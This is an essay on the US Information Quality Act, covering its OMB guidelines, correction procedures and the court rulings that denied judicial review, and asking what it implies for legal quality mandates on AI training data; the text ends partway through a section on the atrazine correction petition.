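# What the Information Quality Act Shows About Legal Quality Rules for AI Training Data

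## The Information Quality Act and the question it raises about AI

The Information Quality Act is a short United States statute enacted in December 2000. It requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish, and it lets people affected by that information request corrections. Formally it is Section 515 of a spending law for fiscal year 2001, the Treasury and General Government Appropriations Act, but some writers call it the Data Quality Act. It covers agency reports, risk assessments, statistics and web pages, and its text contains nothing about artificial intelligence.

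The Information Quality Act is indirectly relevant to AI. AI systems get most of their behaviour from data, and lawmakers in the European Union, China and California have begun to regulate that data. Some of their rules are data-quality mandates, meaning legal duties that data meet a standard such as accuracy, objectivity or representativeness. Others are disclosure mandates, which require developers to say what data they used but set no standard for it. The Act is a data-quality mandate that has been in use for more than twenty years. People considering whether a law of this kind could control what AI systems learn can at least look at how the Act has worked on the narrower problem of what a government publishes.

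### The text and how it passed

The statute has two parts. The first directs the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' budgets, regulations and paperwork, to issue guidelines by 30 September 2001 for "ensuring and maximizing the quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity of information" that agencies disseminate. The second lists what those guidelines must require. Each agency must write its own guidelines within a year, create "administrative mechanisms allowing affected persons to seek and obtain correction" of information that doesn't meet the guidelines, and report periodically to OMB on the number and kind of complaints it receives about accuracy and how it handled them. *The Information Quality Act* (Copeland and Simpson, 2004), a report for Congress's research service, reprints the whole law in two paragraphs.

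Congress passed the Information Quality Act as a rider, a clause on a separate subject attached to a spending bill, in this case one of more than 700 pages. No committee held a hearing or filed a report on it, and nobody debated it. Copeland and Simpson write that Representative Jo Ann Emerson is generally regarded as its sponsor, and that some press reports credit Jim Tozzi, a former OMB official. Emerson added it "at the last second", according to *Background on Data Quality Guidelines* by the Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group. Funk and Lubbers, in *Information Quality Act*, cite it as a statutory note to a section of the Paperwork Reduction Act.

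The thin legislative record matters because the statute defines none of its four key nouns. Lawyers usually look to committee reports and floor speeches to learn what Congress meant by a word like "objectivity," but here they find none. In practice, OMB's interpretation became most of the law's content.

The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 already directed agencies to improve the quality and usefulness of their information, and an OMB circular already covered how they released it. The rider added a statutory basis for individual complaints and an official count of them. The Shelby Amendment, an earlier rider from 1998, took a different approach to improving agency science. It directed OMB to make data from federally funded research available on public request, but it did not require the data to be of good quality.

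Business groups had high hopes for the Act. Copeland and Simpson quote the US Chamber of Commerce predicting "a revolutionary impact on the regulatory process". Environmental and consumer groups also expected a major impact, but they feared that regulated companies would use the law to slow or stop new health and safety rules.

### What "quality" came to mean

The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) uses quality as an umbrella term for utility, integrity and objectivity. Utility is the usefulness of information to its intended users, including the public. Integrity is the protection of information against unauthorised access or revision, so that nobody corrupts or falsifies it. Objectivity is the main requirement and applies to both substance and presentation. In substance, information must be accurate,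 reliable and unbiased, and if it is scientific, financial or statistical, the agency must have used sound research methods. In presentation, it must be accurate, clear, complete and unbiased, which can require an agency to publish additional material for context and identify its sources.

All this applies only to information that an agency disseminates, and OMB drew that line with some care. Dissemination is distribution to the public that an agency starts or sponsors. An agency sponsors a release when it directs an outsider to publish something or keeps the power to approve it beforehand. The definition leaves out:

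- distribution limited to government employees, contractors or grantees
- sharing and use of information within and between agencies
- answers to freedom-of-information requests
- letters to individuals, press releases, archival records, public filings, subpoenas and adjudications

The Act also doesn't cover a scientist who publishes results from a federal grant as any academic would. But it does cover the same study if the agency later releases it in a way that suggests agreement, or relies on it to support a proposed regulation. These distinctions have decided cases. Copeland and Simpson report that the Forest Service refused a request to correct its guidance on livestock grazing and threatened species, saying it had never "disseminated" the data.

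The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) allowed agencies to generally presume that scientific data and results are objective if they have passed formal, independent, external peer review. A person who disagrees has to make a "persuasive showing" to the contrary. OMB did not think peer review was sufficient for everything, though some commenters wanted journal review to be enough to establish objectivity. In response, it pointed to a paper in *Science* whose results a researcher had deliberately falsified, and it asked for further checks on information likely to have an important effect.

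That category is called influential information, meaning scientific, financial or statistical information that an agency can reasonably expect to have a "clear and substantial impact" on important public policies or private decisions. The agency must be open enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to redo the analysis. Results must be "capable of being substantially reproduced", which OMB defined to mean that someone who applies identical methods to the original data would get similar results, within an acceptable margin of error. The more important the information, the smaller that margin. Nobody has to carry out the reanalysis before publication. The test is stricter for analyses than for raw data, because some data cannot ethically or practically be gathered twice (OMB's example is radiation exposure after Chernobyl). If privacy or trade secrets prevent the agency from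 releasing the data, it must instead run especially rigorous robustness checks, such as testing whether a figure depends on the choice of statistical method. It must still disclose its data sources, methods and assumptions.

A hypothetical case in the same document has some bearing on AI. Two agencies release five peer-reviewed studies in 2002, and neither expects any of them to affect policy, so the reproducibility test does not apply. Three years later, one of the agencies bases a far-reaching regulation on the five studies. It must then examine whether they meet the test, even though the studies have not changed. The standard depends on how the information is used, so an agency that does not yet know the use cannot say definitively which standard applies.

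OMB softened all this by giving agencies considerable discretion. It said that quality "comes at a cost" and that agencies should weigh the cost against the benefit. They may reject complaints made in bad faith or without justification, and need "undertake only the degree of correction that they conclude is appropriate".

### One request, from filing to appeal

The procedure starts with a complaint called a request for correction. Copeland and Simpson summarise one of the clearer early examples, filed by the Chemical Products Corporation. The National Toxicology Program, a federal body that tests whether substances are harmful, had put the abstract of a draft technical report on its website. The company asked the programme to remove the abstract because a sample in the underlying studies had contained a contaminant, which in the company's view made the report invalid. The programme added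 a note about the contaminant but left the abstract up.

The company appealed. OMB's guidelines require agencies to offer an appeal, and they do not let the office that released the information both give the first answer and resolve the dispute. On appeal, the programme removed the abstract altogether. It said further work was under way and would go into a revised abstract and report, which would go through peer review before publication.

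So the procedure can work, at least when the fault can be checked, as with a contaminated sample. The same company also asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reconsider its reference dose for barium, an estimate of how much a person can safely swallow each day. That is a matter of scientific judgement, and the EPA at first refused. It later agreed to explain its use of the animal data more openly and to send the revision to independent reviewers, but it did not commit to changing the dose. OMB's own review of the first year found that agencies more widely had turned down most of the serious requests in the same way, by defending their interpretation of the science as reasonable.

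The Act prompted few requests for correction. Agencies logged 24,618 requests in fiscal year 2003, but 24,433 asked for changes to flood-insurance maps, a service that existed before the Act. OMB counted about 35 substantive requests that the Act had prompted, 16 of which went to appeal. The watchdog group OMB Watch counted 98 challenges, so the total depends heavily on what one counts. Most agencies had promised answers within 60 to 90 days, but eight requests took more than five months.

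### The 2004 bulletin and the 2019 memorandum

A correction comes after the public has seen the error, so in December 2004 OMB tried to have some of the checking done before release. It issued a bulletin on peer review, published the following month in the Federal Register (2005), the government's official journal. The bulletin requires agencies to have influential scientific information peer reviewed before they disseminate it, by people who did not help produce it, and to publish the reviewers' report. Stricter rules apply to "highly influential" scientific assessments, those that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year or that are novel, controversial or precedent-setting. For these, the agency generally may not use its own scientists as reviewers and must respond to the review in writing.

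The bulletin has wide exemptions, including for permit decisions, urgent health information, routine official statistics and financial data. It also states that it creates no right that a person could enforce against the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* reports that the first draft drew nearly 200 comments, and that some observers worried that central control of peer review would invite political manipulation. The final version left agencies substantial discretion to decide what counts as influential, and therefore what needs review.

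*Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (Vought, 2019), a memorandum by Russell Vought, then acting director of OMB, was the next large revision. It made "fitness for purpose" the main test, so information must meet a higher standard when its likely use is more important. Much of the memorandum deals with requests for correction, which agencies had sometimes taken a year or more to answer. It gives agencies 120 days to reply unless the requester agrees to wait longer. It also requires them to answer data-quality arguments point by point and to keep the people who wrote the first reply out of the appeal. Agencies must now show draft replies to OMB before sending them, which gives the White House influence over decisions that each agency used to make on its own.

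Vought also wrote that when influential results come from a statistical model or a machine-learning system, reproducibility requires at least openness about the methods, algorithms, parameters and assumptions. A footnote extends the guidelines to any present or future form of AI used to create information the federal government disseminates. Agencies that release datasets must document them well enough for outsiders to judge whether the data suit their own purposes.

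In December 2023, the Office of Management and Budget followed up by answering agencies' questions in *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), which leans instead towards agency discretion. People can use a request for correction to challenge factual errors, wrong attributions, faulty data or misapplied statistics, but not to reargue a policy. If a requester cites research that appeared after the agency published its information, the agency may set that research aside until the next scheduled revision.

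### How a model learns, and what "quality" means for its data

Training data are the text, images or other material from which an AI model's behaviour is learned. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a program runs through an enormous collection of web pages, books, computer code and other text, and at each point nudges the parameters so that the token which actually came next becomes a little more probable. Written out, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make this average small over a text of $T$ tokens:

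$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the token $x_t$, given everything before it. The formula has no term for truth. A page with the wrong date for a battle pushes the parameters towards that date by the same mechanism by which a correct page pushes them towards the right one. What the model produces depends on how often each version appears, the text around it, and everything else in the collection.

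Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses much less material. Developers train the model further on written examples of good answers, on judgements about which of two answers is better, or on tasks whose results a program can check. This stage turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions and declines certain requests. The examples and judgements are also training data, and a law that covered only text from the web would not apply to them.

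"Quality" has at least five meanings when applied to training data, and a collection can easily be good in one sense and bad in another. A pirated medical textbook may be accurate but unlawfully copied. Patient records from a single city hospital can be accurate and lawfully obtained, yet unrepresentative of the country where a diagnostic tool will operate. A dataset full of mistakes may have perfect provenance, the record of where data came from, who made them, on what terms someone obtained them and how they were changed. Developers often use "quality" in a fifth sense, for whatever makes the trained model better at its task. In that sense, scam e-mails are excellent material for training a model to recognise scams, though little in them is true. Novels are useful for training a model on how people write, though the ordinary idea of accuracy doesn't apply to them.

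OMB's definitions fit AI training data unevenly. Objectivity covers accuracy and, because it requires agencies to identify sources, part of provenance. Its requirement that information be "unbiased" could extend to representativeness. Integrity comes close to covering data poisoning, in which someone places material in training data to change what a model learns, though OMB had tampering with government files in mind. The definitions do not cover lawfulness. Utility is hard to apply because it depends on the intended use. An agency releasing unemployment figures has a fair idea of who will read them. The developer of a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products, is in the position of the agency with the five studies, except that new uses keep appearing.

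A more basic obstacle is that the Act applies only to federal agencies that disseminate information. Private developers are not federal agencies, and collecting text to train a model is not dissemination. The Act also would not cover a model that an agency trained purely for its own staff, because OMB excluded use within the government.

The Act covers only a small part of the text used to train AI models. Developers gather text from public web pages, including federal ones, and the Act governs the federal pages while they are on an agency's site. If someone wins a correction, the agency changes the page. A model trained on the earlier copy keeps whatever it learned from it, and the Act requires nobody to retrain the model or even find out which models used the page. Regulating developers would require a different law or a much altered version of this one.

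### Five questions for any such law

Laws about data use such different vocabulary that comparing them requires a fixed set of questions. Five are enough: who has the duty, what standard applies, when anyone checks compliance, who may complain, and what happens after a breach.

The duty under the Act applies to the agencies that the Paperwork Reduction Act covers. These are the Cabinet departments, independent regulators such as the Federal Communications Commission, and other bodies such as the EPA. The duty does not apply to the Federal Election Commission or to government-owned laboratories that contractors operate.

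The standard requires information to have utility, objectivity and integrity. The required level rises with the information's importance, and the agency largely sets it for itself. The agency also decides what is influential, and has poor incentives when doing so. According to Copeland and Simpson, OMB found in the first year that some agencies hesitated to apply the label to requests, partly because their lawyers worried about the consequences.

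An agency reviews its own information before release, with outside reviewers for influential science, and reviews it again if somebody complains. Between release and any complaint, no outside inspector samples what agencies publish.

The Act lets "affected persons" complain but does not define the phrase. They first have to find the procedure. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 19 agencies that had guidelines and found "information quality" links on the home pages of only four. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Quality* page lists no requests from 2003 to 2022, and the National Archives' *Information Quality Correction Requests* page lists none for fiscal years 2021 to 2025. The lack of requests could mean that the agencies' information is good or that few people know they can object, and the counts alone cannot show which.

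After a breach, the complainant can get whatever correction the agency considers appropriate and can then appeal within the same agency. The agency includes the complaint in its annual report to OMB. The Act provides for no fines or damages. In June 2004, the first federal court to consider the question held that the Act gives private parties no right to sue.

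## The salt industry's lawsuit and the rulings that followed

The June 2004 ruling came from a federal district court in Minnesota, in litigation over the Missouri River. Business groups already had a case under way about salt, and industry officials said they would use it to overturn the Missouri River precedent, according to a report that the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (2004) posted that July. The Center is a Washington group that Jim Tozzi co-founded, and its staff had worked on the Act before Congress passed it. The industry's plan failed, and later courts have quoted the salt case when rejecting other people's suits.

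### What the salt producers asked for

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), paid for DASH-Sodium, a trial with 412 participants that compared a typical American diet with the DASH diet, which is rich in fruit, vegetables and low-fat dairy products. The researchers tested each diet at three levels of sodium: 3,300, 2,400 and 1,500 milligrams a day. They reported in January 2001 that eating the DASH diet and cutting sodium each lowered blood pressure substantially, and that the results should apply to most people in the United States. The institute turned this into public advice, announcing in a December 2001 news release that the diet with less sodium lowers blood pressure "for all persons".

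In May 2003 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Salt Institute (2003) filed a request for correction, objecting to the word "all". (The Salt Institute was a trade association of salt producers.) The researchers had designed the trial to analyse subgroups by race, sex, age and existing high blood pressure, but their first paper gave no figures for those groups. A second paper did, but it mostly compared the highest sodium level with the lowest and left out the middle one, 2,400 milligrams, which was the limit the government recommended. The Chamber and the Institute also read the second paper as showing no benefit for people under 45 with normal blood pressure who already ate the DASH diet.

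They asked the institute for a table for each subgroup, with the average blood pressure, its standard deviation and the number of people at every sodium level on both diets. They argued that the advice was influential information, so a qualified outsider had to be able to redo the analysis, which nobody could do without those figures. That is a fair reading of OMB's reproducibility test. But they did not ask the institute to change any wording, and wrote that they were "not at this time directly challenging the substantive accuracy" of the statements. This was a strange use of a procedure for correcting errors, and it hurt them later.

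The institute refused in August. The grounds appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Salt Institute's *U.S. Chamber/Salt Institute Information Quality Appeal* (2003), so they come from the losing side:

- The advice was not "influential", because the institute could not reasonably determine that it would have a clear and substantial impact.
- Independent experts had peer reviewed the trial.
- The advice rested on all the available evidence and not on this trial alone.
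- The researchers planned to release the data some time in 2004.
- A request for data belonged under the Freedom of Information Act.

The denial that the information was influential is hard to take seriously. Under NIH's own guidelines, its recommendations about health practice could count as influential, and the institute wanted Americans to change what they ate. But OMB's guidelines let the agency decide for itself whether the information was influential.

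The institute relabelled the petition as a freedom-of-information request and then denied it because the researchers, not the agency, held the data. The Shelby Amendment was meant to fix that problem, but it applied only to grants awarded after 17 April 2000, and the grants for this trial were older. On appeal inside NIH, the two groups also asked the institute to take down its statements until it released the data. NIH refused again, and they sued.

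### The 2004 dismissal and the 2006 appeal

In November 2004, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia dismissed the case, *Salt Institute v. Thompson*, on two independent grounds. One was standing, the requirement that a person who sues has suffered a concrete injury that a court can remedy. The plaintiffs had alleged injury only in general terms. Margaret Clune recounts in *Ossifying Ossification*, a 2006 article for the Center for Progressive Reform, that the judge had to guess what they meant and supposed that consumers might read the advice and buy less salt. The judge found none of the alleged harms concrete enough.

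The other ground was that no law entitled the plaintiffs to have a court review whether the agency had acted lawfully. The Act does not provide for lawsuits, so the plaintiffs had to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies. That statute excludes decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, and the judge found that these included decisions about whether to correct information. OMB had told agencies to make corrections only "where appropriate", which gives a judge very little basis for deciding whether a refusal was lawful.

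The Justice Department also made an argument based on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally lets courts review only "final" agency action. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either settles someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. Advice about salt doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. It may cost a salt company a lot of money, but courts have usually treated that as a practical consequence rather than a legal one.

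In March 2006, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and its neighbours, affirmed on narrower reasoning in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt*. Judge Michael Luttig, writing for a unanimous panel, began with a rule from earlier Supreme Court cases that a statute can create a legal right whose violation counts as an injury. The common law gives no general right to correct information from the government, so the plaintiffs needed to find one in the Act. But Luttig wrote, "By its terms, this statute creates no legal rights in any third parties." The Act orders OMB to write guidelines and lists what they must contain. Because the plaintiffs had no right to information or to its correctness, they had no injury and therefore no standing.

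The plaintiffs relied on *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), in which the Supreme Court let voters sue over information they had not received. Luttig replied that *Akins* concerned whether a lack of information is a concrete enough harm, while the salt case depended on whether Congress had granted a right to the information at all. The election statute in *Akins* granted that right by requiring the commission to make filings available for public inspection.

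The comparison with *Akins* matters for the choice between data-quality mandates and disclosure mandates. A court can enforce a duty to publish a document by checking whether it was published, but a duty to ensure quality is much harder to turn into something that a particular person is owed.

Luttig's opinion quotes but does not discuss the Act's requirement for mechanisms that allow affected persons to "seek and obtain correction". This is a weakness, because "obtain" seems to promise more than a reply. The best defence of the opinion is that the clause is an instruction to OMB about what to require of agencies, so any benefit to the public is two steps removed. That reading is reasonable, but a court more sympathetic to the salt producers could have argued the opposite at length.

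Luttig's opinion also left out lost sales, listing the injuries as the missing data and the alleged incorrectness of the statements. A company that could prove a financial loss could therefore argue that the decision did not apply to it. Few people made that distinction at the time. The Center for Effective Government called the ruling a definitive statement on whether courts could review these decisions, and industry officials feared that the Act would become useless, according to a report that the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (2006) posted that week.

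### Prime Time's cigars and the word "binding"

Prime Time International, a maker of small cigars with an obvious financial loss, soon went to court. In 2004 Congress had ended price supports for tobacco and compensated farmers through quarterly charges on tobacco companies, based on each company's market share. The Department of Agriculture put Prime Time's share of the cigar market at 4.81 per cent in the first quarter of fiscal year 2005, 6.45 per cent in the second and 7.78 per cent in the third. The company's first bill was $339,719 and its third was $1,152,530. Prime Time produced sales data from the research firm A.C. Nielsen that put its share between 1.05 and 2.5 per cent.

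The gap does not prove that the department was wrong, because Nielsen counted cigars sold over the counter, while the department counted cigars leaving factories and customs, as the tobacco statute defined the market. The department also counted every cigar equally, regardless of how much tobacco it contained, which disadvantaged a maker of small cigars. An official agreed that the complaint about equal counting was "philosophically well founded" but thought the statute required it.

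Prime Time used the Act to ask the department to disclose and correct the underlying data. The department never replied. A district court dismissed the claim, holding that the Act gave the company no right to disclosure or correction and that the department's silence was not final agency action.

In *Prime Time International Company v. Vilsack* (2010), Judge Judith Rogers, writing for the D.C. Circuit appeals court, affirmed the dismissal for a different reason. OMB's definition of dissemination excludes adjudications, meaning decisions about particular parties, and setting one company's bill is an adjudication. The department had not raised this point in the lower court, but the panel relied on it anyway because it considered the answer "beyond any doubt."

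The company still won its claim under the tobacco statute, which gave it a right to appeal its bill. Rogers held that the statute did not clearly require counting every cigar equally, sent the matter back to the department, and called the discrepancy in the market figures "troubling". The court considered the complaint about bad numbers because this statute let the company that had to pay contest them.

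Industry lawyers were more interested in Rogers's statement that Congress had given OMB authority "to develop binding guidelines", which was part of her explanation for deferring to OMB's definition. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency action that is contrary to law. If the guidelines are binding law, an agency that refuses a correction they require has broken the law, and a court can step in even though the Information Quality Act never mentions lawsuits. Rogers had also avoided ruling on the lower court's holding that the Act creates no rights, which suggested that the question was still open in the D.C. Circuit, where many of the most important cases against federal agencies are decided.

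William Kelly (2018) gives the fullest version of this argument in *A Closer and More Current Look at the "Information Quality Act"*. Kelly was general counsel of the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness for almost twenty years and helped develop the Act. The Act tells OMB to issue its guidelines "under" a section of the Paperwork Reduction Act headed "Rules and regulations", so Kelly argues that the guidelines are rules despite their name. Kelly also disputes the usual claim that the Act has almost no legislative history, because it carries out provisions of the Paperwork Reduction Act whose history goes back to 1980. Kelly thinks judges have treated the question of review "shabbily" and some plaintiffs have argued it badly.

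Relying on the word "binding" creates a problem, because all of the guidelines would then be law, including the exclusions and the passages that give agencies discretion over how much to correct, as well as the quality standards. Rogers used the word to uphold an exclusion.

The D.C. Circuit answered the broader argument in 2015, in *Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality v. EPA*, an air-pollution case. It adopted the Fourth Circuit's wording and held that the Act "creates no legal rights in any third parties". The guidelines can still bind agencies, because OMB can hold agencies to them, but an outsider who loses a request for correction cannot sue to enforce them.

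### Press releases, and a report on a collapsed building

Scott Harkonen, a doctor, ran the drug company InterMune. In 2002 its trial of a drug in 330 patients with a fatal lung disease missed its main goal. Harkonen put out a press release whose headline announced a survival benefit, based on patients with mild to moderate disease. A jury convicted him of wire fraud in 2009, and the Justice Department said in a press release that he "lied to the public about the results of a clinical trial".

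Harkonen filed requests for correction with the Department of Justice, objecting among other things to the suggestion that he had falsified test results. The department conceded that he had not changed the data, but held that he had used them to support false conclusions. It also said its guidelines did not cover press releases. Judge John Noonan (2015), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Harkonen v. United States Department of Justice*, agreed that press releases were not covered. The Act does not define "disseminated", and the court found that OMB had made a permissible choice to exclude press releases after hearing from other agencies. Noonan expressly declined to decide whether a person could ever get judicial review of an agency's refusal to correct information under the Act, and never considered whether the press release was accurate.

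The exclusion leaves press releases outside the Information Quality Act, even though they are probably the most widely read things an agency publishes about a named person.

Advocacy groups have brought such cases too. In 2019, in a civil-rights organisation's suit, *Muslim Advocates v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California repeated that the Act does not expressly provide for judicial review or otherwise give private parties a right to sue.

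The most detailed recent treatment of standing is in *Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth v. Raimondo* (2023), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The plaintiff group believes that explosives brought down a third tower, World Trade Center 7, on 11 September 2001. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had concluded in 2008 that fire caused the collapse. The group filed a request for correction in 2020, lost both the request and an administrative appeal, and sued. Three judges applied a two-part test. A plaintiff who claims an injury from lack of information must have been deprived of information that a statute requires somebody to disclose, and must have suffered the kind of harm that Congress meant the disclosure to prevent.

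The group failed the first part. The Act requires no disclosure, and the judges described the guidelines as "internal standards". A separate statute did require a public report on the likely cause of the collapse, but the agency had already published one. The judges observed that the group did not lack information but wanted a court to make the agency endorse the answer the group already thought was right. The group had also spent several hundred thousand dollars on a study to rebut the report, but the judges held that this spending did not create an injury.

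The reasoning does not depend on the theory behind the case being wrong, so a plaintiff with excellent evidence of an error in a federal report would face the same test.

### Why the suits fail

Courts have given three reasons for refusing these cases, and they are easy to run together because Luttig derived one from another.

The lack of a legal right is a fact about what Congress wrote. Congress could change it by adding a sentence to the Act.

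Standing is a constitutional limit on the courts and depends on the plaintiff. Luttig found no injury because Congress had created no right to correct information. He left open whether wrong information would be a concrete enough harm if Congress did create that right. An amendment creating it would therefore help plaintiffs but might not allow all of them to sue. Someone who only wants federal reports to be correct would probably still have trouble. Standing was not an obstacle for Prime Time, which had large bills to pay, including one for more than a million dollars.

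OMB and the agencies have discretion over which information is covered, because they decide what counts as dissemination. A complaint about anything they have left out fails before anyone checks whether the information is accurate. Prime Time and Harkonen both lost this way. In both cases the court relied on *Chevron* deference, a 1984 doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

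The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in June 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), the Court held that the doctrine violated the Administrative Procedure Act and told judges to use independent judgment. A judge deciding what "disseminated" means can no longer accept OMB's interpretation just because it is reasonable.

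This weakens the exclusion of press releases more than the exclusion of adjudications. Posting a press release on a government website is distribution to the public in any ordinary sense, and it would fit OMB's own definition if OMB had not excluded it. Adjudications usually come with their own appeals, so a judge has a separate reason to think that Congress did not mean to add another.

Even so, *Loper Bright* probably changes little. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* points out that deference mattered only when a judge disagreed with a reading but found it reasonable. Rogers and Noonan gave no sign that they disagreed with OMB. The Supreme Court also said it was not reopening earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*, so both rulings remain precedents in their circuits. How firmly lower courts will follow such precedents is less settled. Craig (2025),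 in the *Minnesota Law Review*, examines that question and uses three case studies to illustrate the courts' diverging approaches.

The Court also accepted that Congress may delegate discretion to an agency, and the Act directs OMB to write the guidelines. A government lawyer would argue that writing them includes deciding what they cover. That would be a closer question than the one Noonan faced. If the court decided that the guidelines covered press releases, Harkonen might well have standing, because his reputation is at stake. But he would still need a law that gave him a right to the correction, and *Loper Bright* does not provide one.

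### A retraction duty that reached a judge

A September 2025 ruling under a different statute, the Consumer Product Safety Act, shows how much a few words in a law can matter. The act requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to have procedures to ensure that its safety information is accurate and not misleading. If the commission finds that it has published inaccurate information that reflects badly on a product, it "shall" take reasonable steps to publish a retraction in a way equivalent to the original publication. The commission's regulations let manufacturers request a retraction and commit the commission to giving them a prompt written decision with reasons.

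Dreamland Baby sells weighted sleep sacks and swaddles for infants. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's website advised parents not to use weighted blankets or swaddles, and linked to two health agencies' pages that cited no data. Dreamland asked for a retraction in July 2024, and the commission refused about five weeks later. In *Dreamland Baby Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government did not contest that this refusal was final action a court could review.

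The judge dismissed most of the company's claims but kept the claim that the refusal was arbitrary. The commission had data on 13 incidents involving weighted sleep products, five of them fatal. The judge thought the commission's decision would seem reasonable if it had relied on those data, but arbitrary if agencies had merely cited one another in a "data-less echo chamber". The commission's letter did not make clear which had happened, so the judge wanted to see the record.

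The ruling is only preliminary, and the judge did not have to decide the point about final action because the government conceded it. But Dreamland's complaint closely resembles the salt producers'. In both, people who sell a product object to federal health advice about it and ask what evidence supports the advice. Unlike the salt producers, Dreamland got a judge to ask that question, and the judge did not have to decide whether the products were safe.

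Groups of every political kind face the same problem without such a statute. In March 2026 the same judge dismissed a suit by the Sierra Club, the Union of Concerned Scientists and others over climate and environmental-justice tools that agencies had removed from their websites in early 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) held that the groups lacked standing because they had not "demonstrated a cognizable legal right to the information they seek" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit over feds' climate data erasure*). The judge added that an organisation is not entitled to receive information "in a particular form", according to Bloomberg Government's *Green Groups Lawsuit Over Deleted Climate Mapping Tools Tossed* (2026).

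### Whether Congress should let the courts in

After the salt ruling, the Chamber of Commerce renewed its call for Congress to provide judicial review. One argument for review is that some agency publications act as what Kelly calls "back-door regulation". A warning on a government website can remove a product from stores as effectively as a ban, but a ban goes through public comment and can be challenged in court. Another argument is that officials can be wrong, or biased by the institution they work for, and the Act lets the agency judge whether it made a mistake. Kelly thinks outside enforcement would increase public trust in what agencies publish.

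The unanswered requests are the best evidence on this side. Prime Time never got a reply. In a piece for the Paragon Health Institute, a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, writes that the group sent the Food and Drug Administration a request about its targets for sodium in processed food. The agency was supposed to reply within 60 days but had not done so a year later. The writer belongs to the group that filed the request, but the missing reply is easy to check. An agency that ignores a deadline under the Act risks little more than a complaint from OMB.

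Clune argues against judicial review. She says many requests for correction are really attacks on policy. Companies ask agencies to withdraw inconvenient documents, or treat an agency's caution about incomplete evidence as an error. She cites the salt petition as an example because it asked for data, not a correction. Reviewing such requests would require courts to settle policy questions that Congress gave to agencies. She also expects "ossification", the slowing of regulation as agencies spend more effort preparing for lawsuits, and she expects the rich and well organised to benefit most because they can afford to litigate over a web page. The Center for Progressive Reform has since opposed efforts to revive the Act and welcomed the salt ruling, which it described as the work of conservative judges.

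Clune argues persuasively against full judicial review of scientific judgments. A court that had to decide whether eating less salt lowers everyone's blood pressure would be doing the institute's job with less knowledge. Her argument is weaker against courts checking whether an agency replied and gave reasons. Judges do that routinely, it takes no expertise in hypertension, and the *Dreamland* ruling suggests they can do it while deferring heavily to the agency. This kind of review would add some work for agencies and courts, and some companies would certainly use it to cause delay.

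The U.S. House of Representatives has passed a bill on the Act, *HR 6329*, that would extend the agencies' own correction procedures to more of the evidence behind rules and guidance. A court-enforceable right to a reasoned answer would be a different kind of change. It would have got Prime Time a reply, but the salt producers still wouldn't have got their tables, because the institute didn't have them.

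## The atrazine petition and who used the correction procedure

Since courts would not review refusals, the Act's effect depended on how agencies handled requests for correction. Jim Tozzi's Center for Regulatory Effectiveness sent one of the first to the EPA in 2002, within three months of the procedure opening. It asked the agency to change what it had published about frogs and atrazine, a weedkiller. The Kansas Corn Growers Association and the Triazine Network, a coalition of farm groups that use atrazine and related chemicals, joined the request.

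### The evidence and the request

Farmers spray atrazine mostly on corn, and Syngenta is its largest manufacturer. In 2002 the EPA was partway through "reregistering" it. According to an EPA letter about the review, this process compares older pesticides with current health and environmental standards, and the agency may restrict or ban any that fall short. The wildlife chapter of the EPA's assessment, dated April 2002, stated that atrazine has endocrine (hormonal) effects in various organisms, including frogs.

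The best-known evidence came from Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who reported that low concentrations of atrazine demasculinised and feminised amphibians in the laboratory and in the wild. Beyond Pesticides, a group that campaigns against pesticides, wrote in *Data Quality Act Hamstrings Pesticide Regulation* (2004) that some frogs developed both male and female sex organs at 0.1 parts per billion. Syngenta and scientists it funded disputed Hayes's findings. In *There Is No Denying This* (2004), Hayes reviewed the company-funded studies and defended the original results.

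The petition made two arguments. One was that Syngenta-funded scientists had not fully reproduced the frog results. That is an ordinary scientific objection, and it fits OMB's interest in reproducibility. The other was much more ambitious. OMB Watch's *Data Quality's First Test* describes it, and it can be set out in four steps:

1. The information an agency publishes has to be reliable.
2. A test result is reliable only if somebody has validated the test, which means showing that it measures what it should and gives consistent results in different laboratories.
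3. The government was still developing the protocols for validating tests of hormonal effects.
4. No such test was therefore reliable yet, and the EPA should say that "there is no reliable evidence" that atrazine causes these effects.

The second step is the weak one because a careful experiment can be evidence even without a standard, validated test, though such a test makes results easier to trust and compare. OMB's guidelines asked for sound research methods and let agencies presume that peer-reviewed results are objective, and Hayes had published in peer-reviewed journals.

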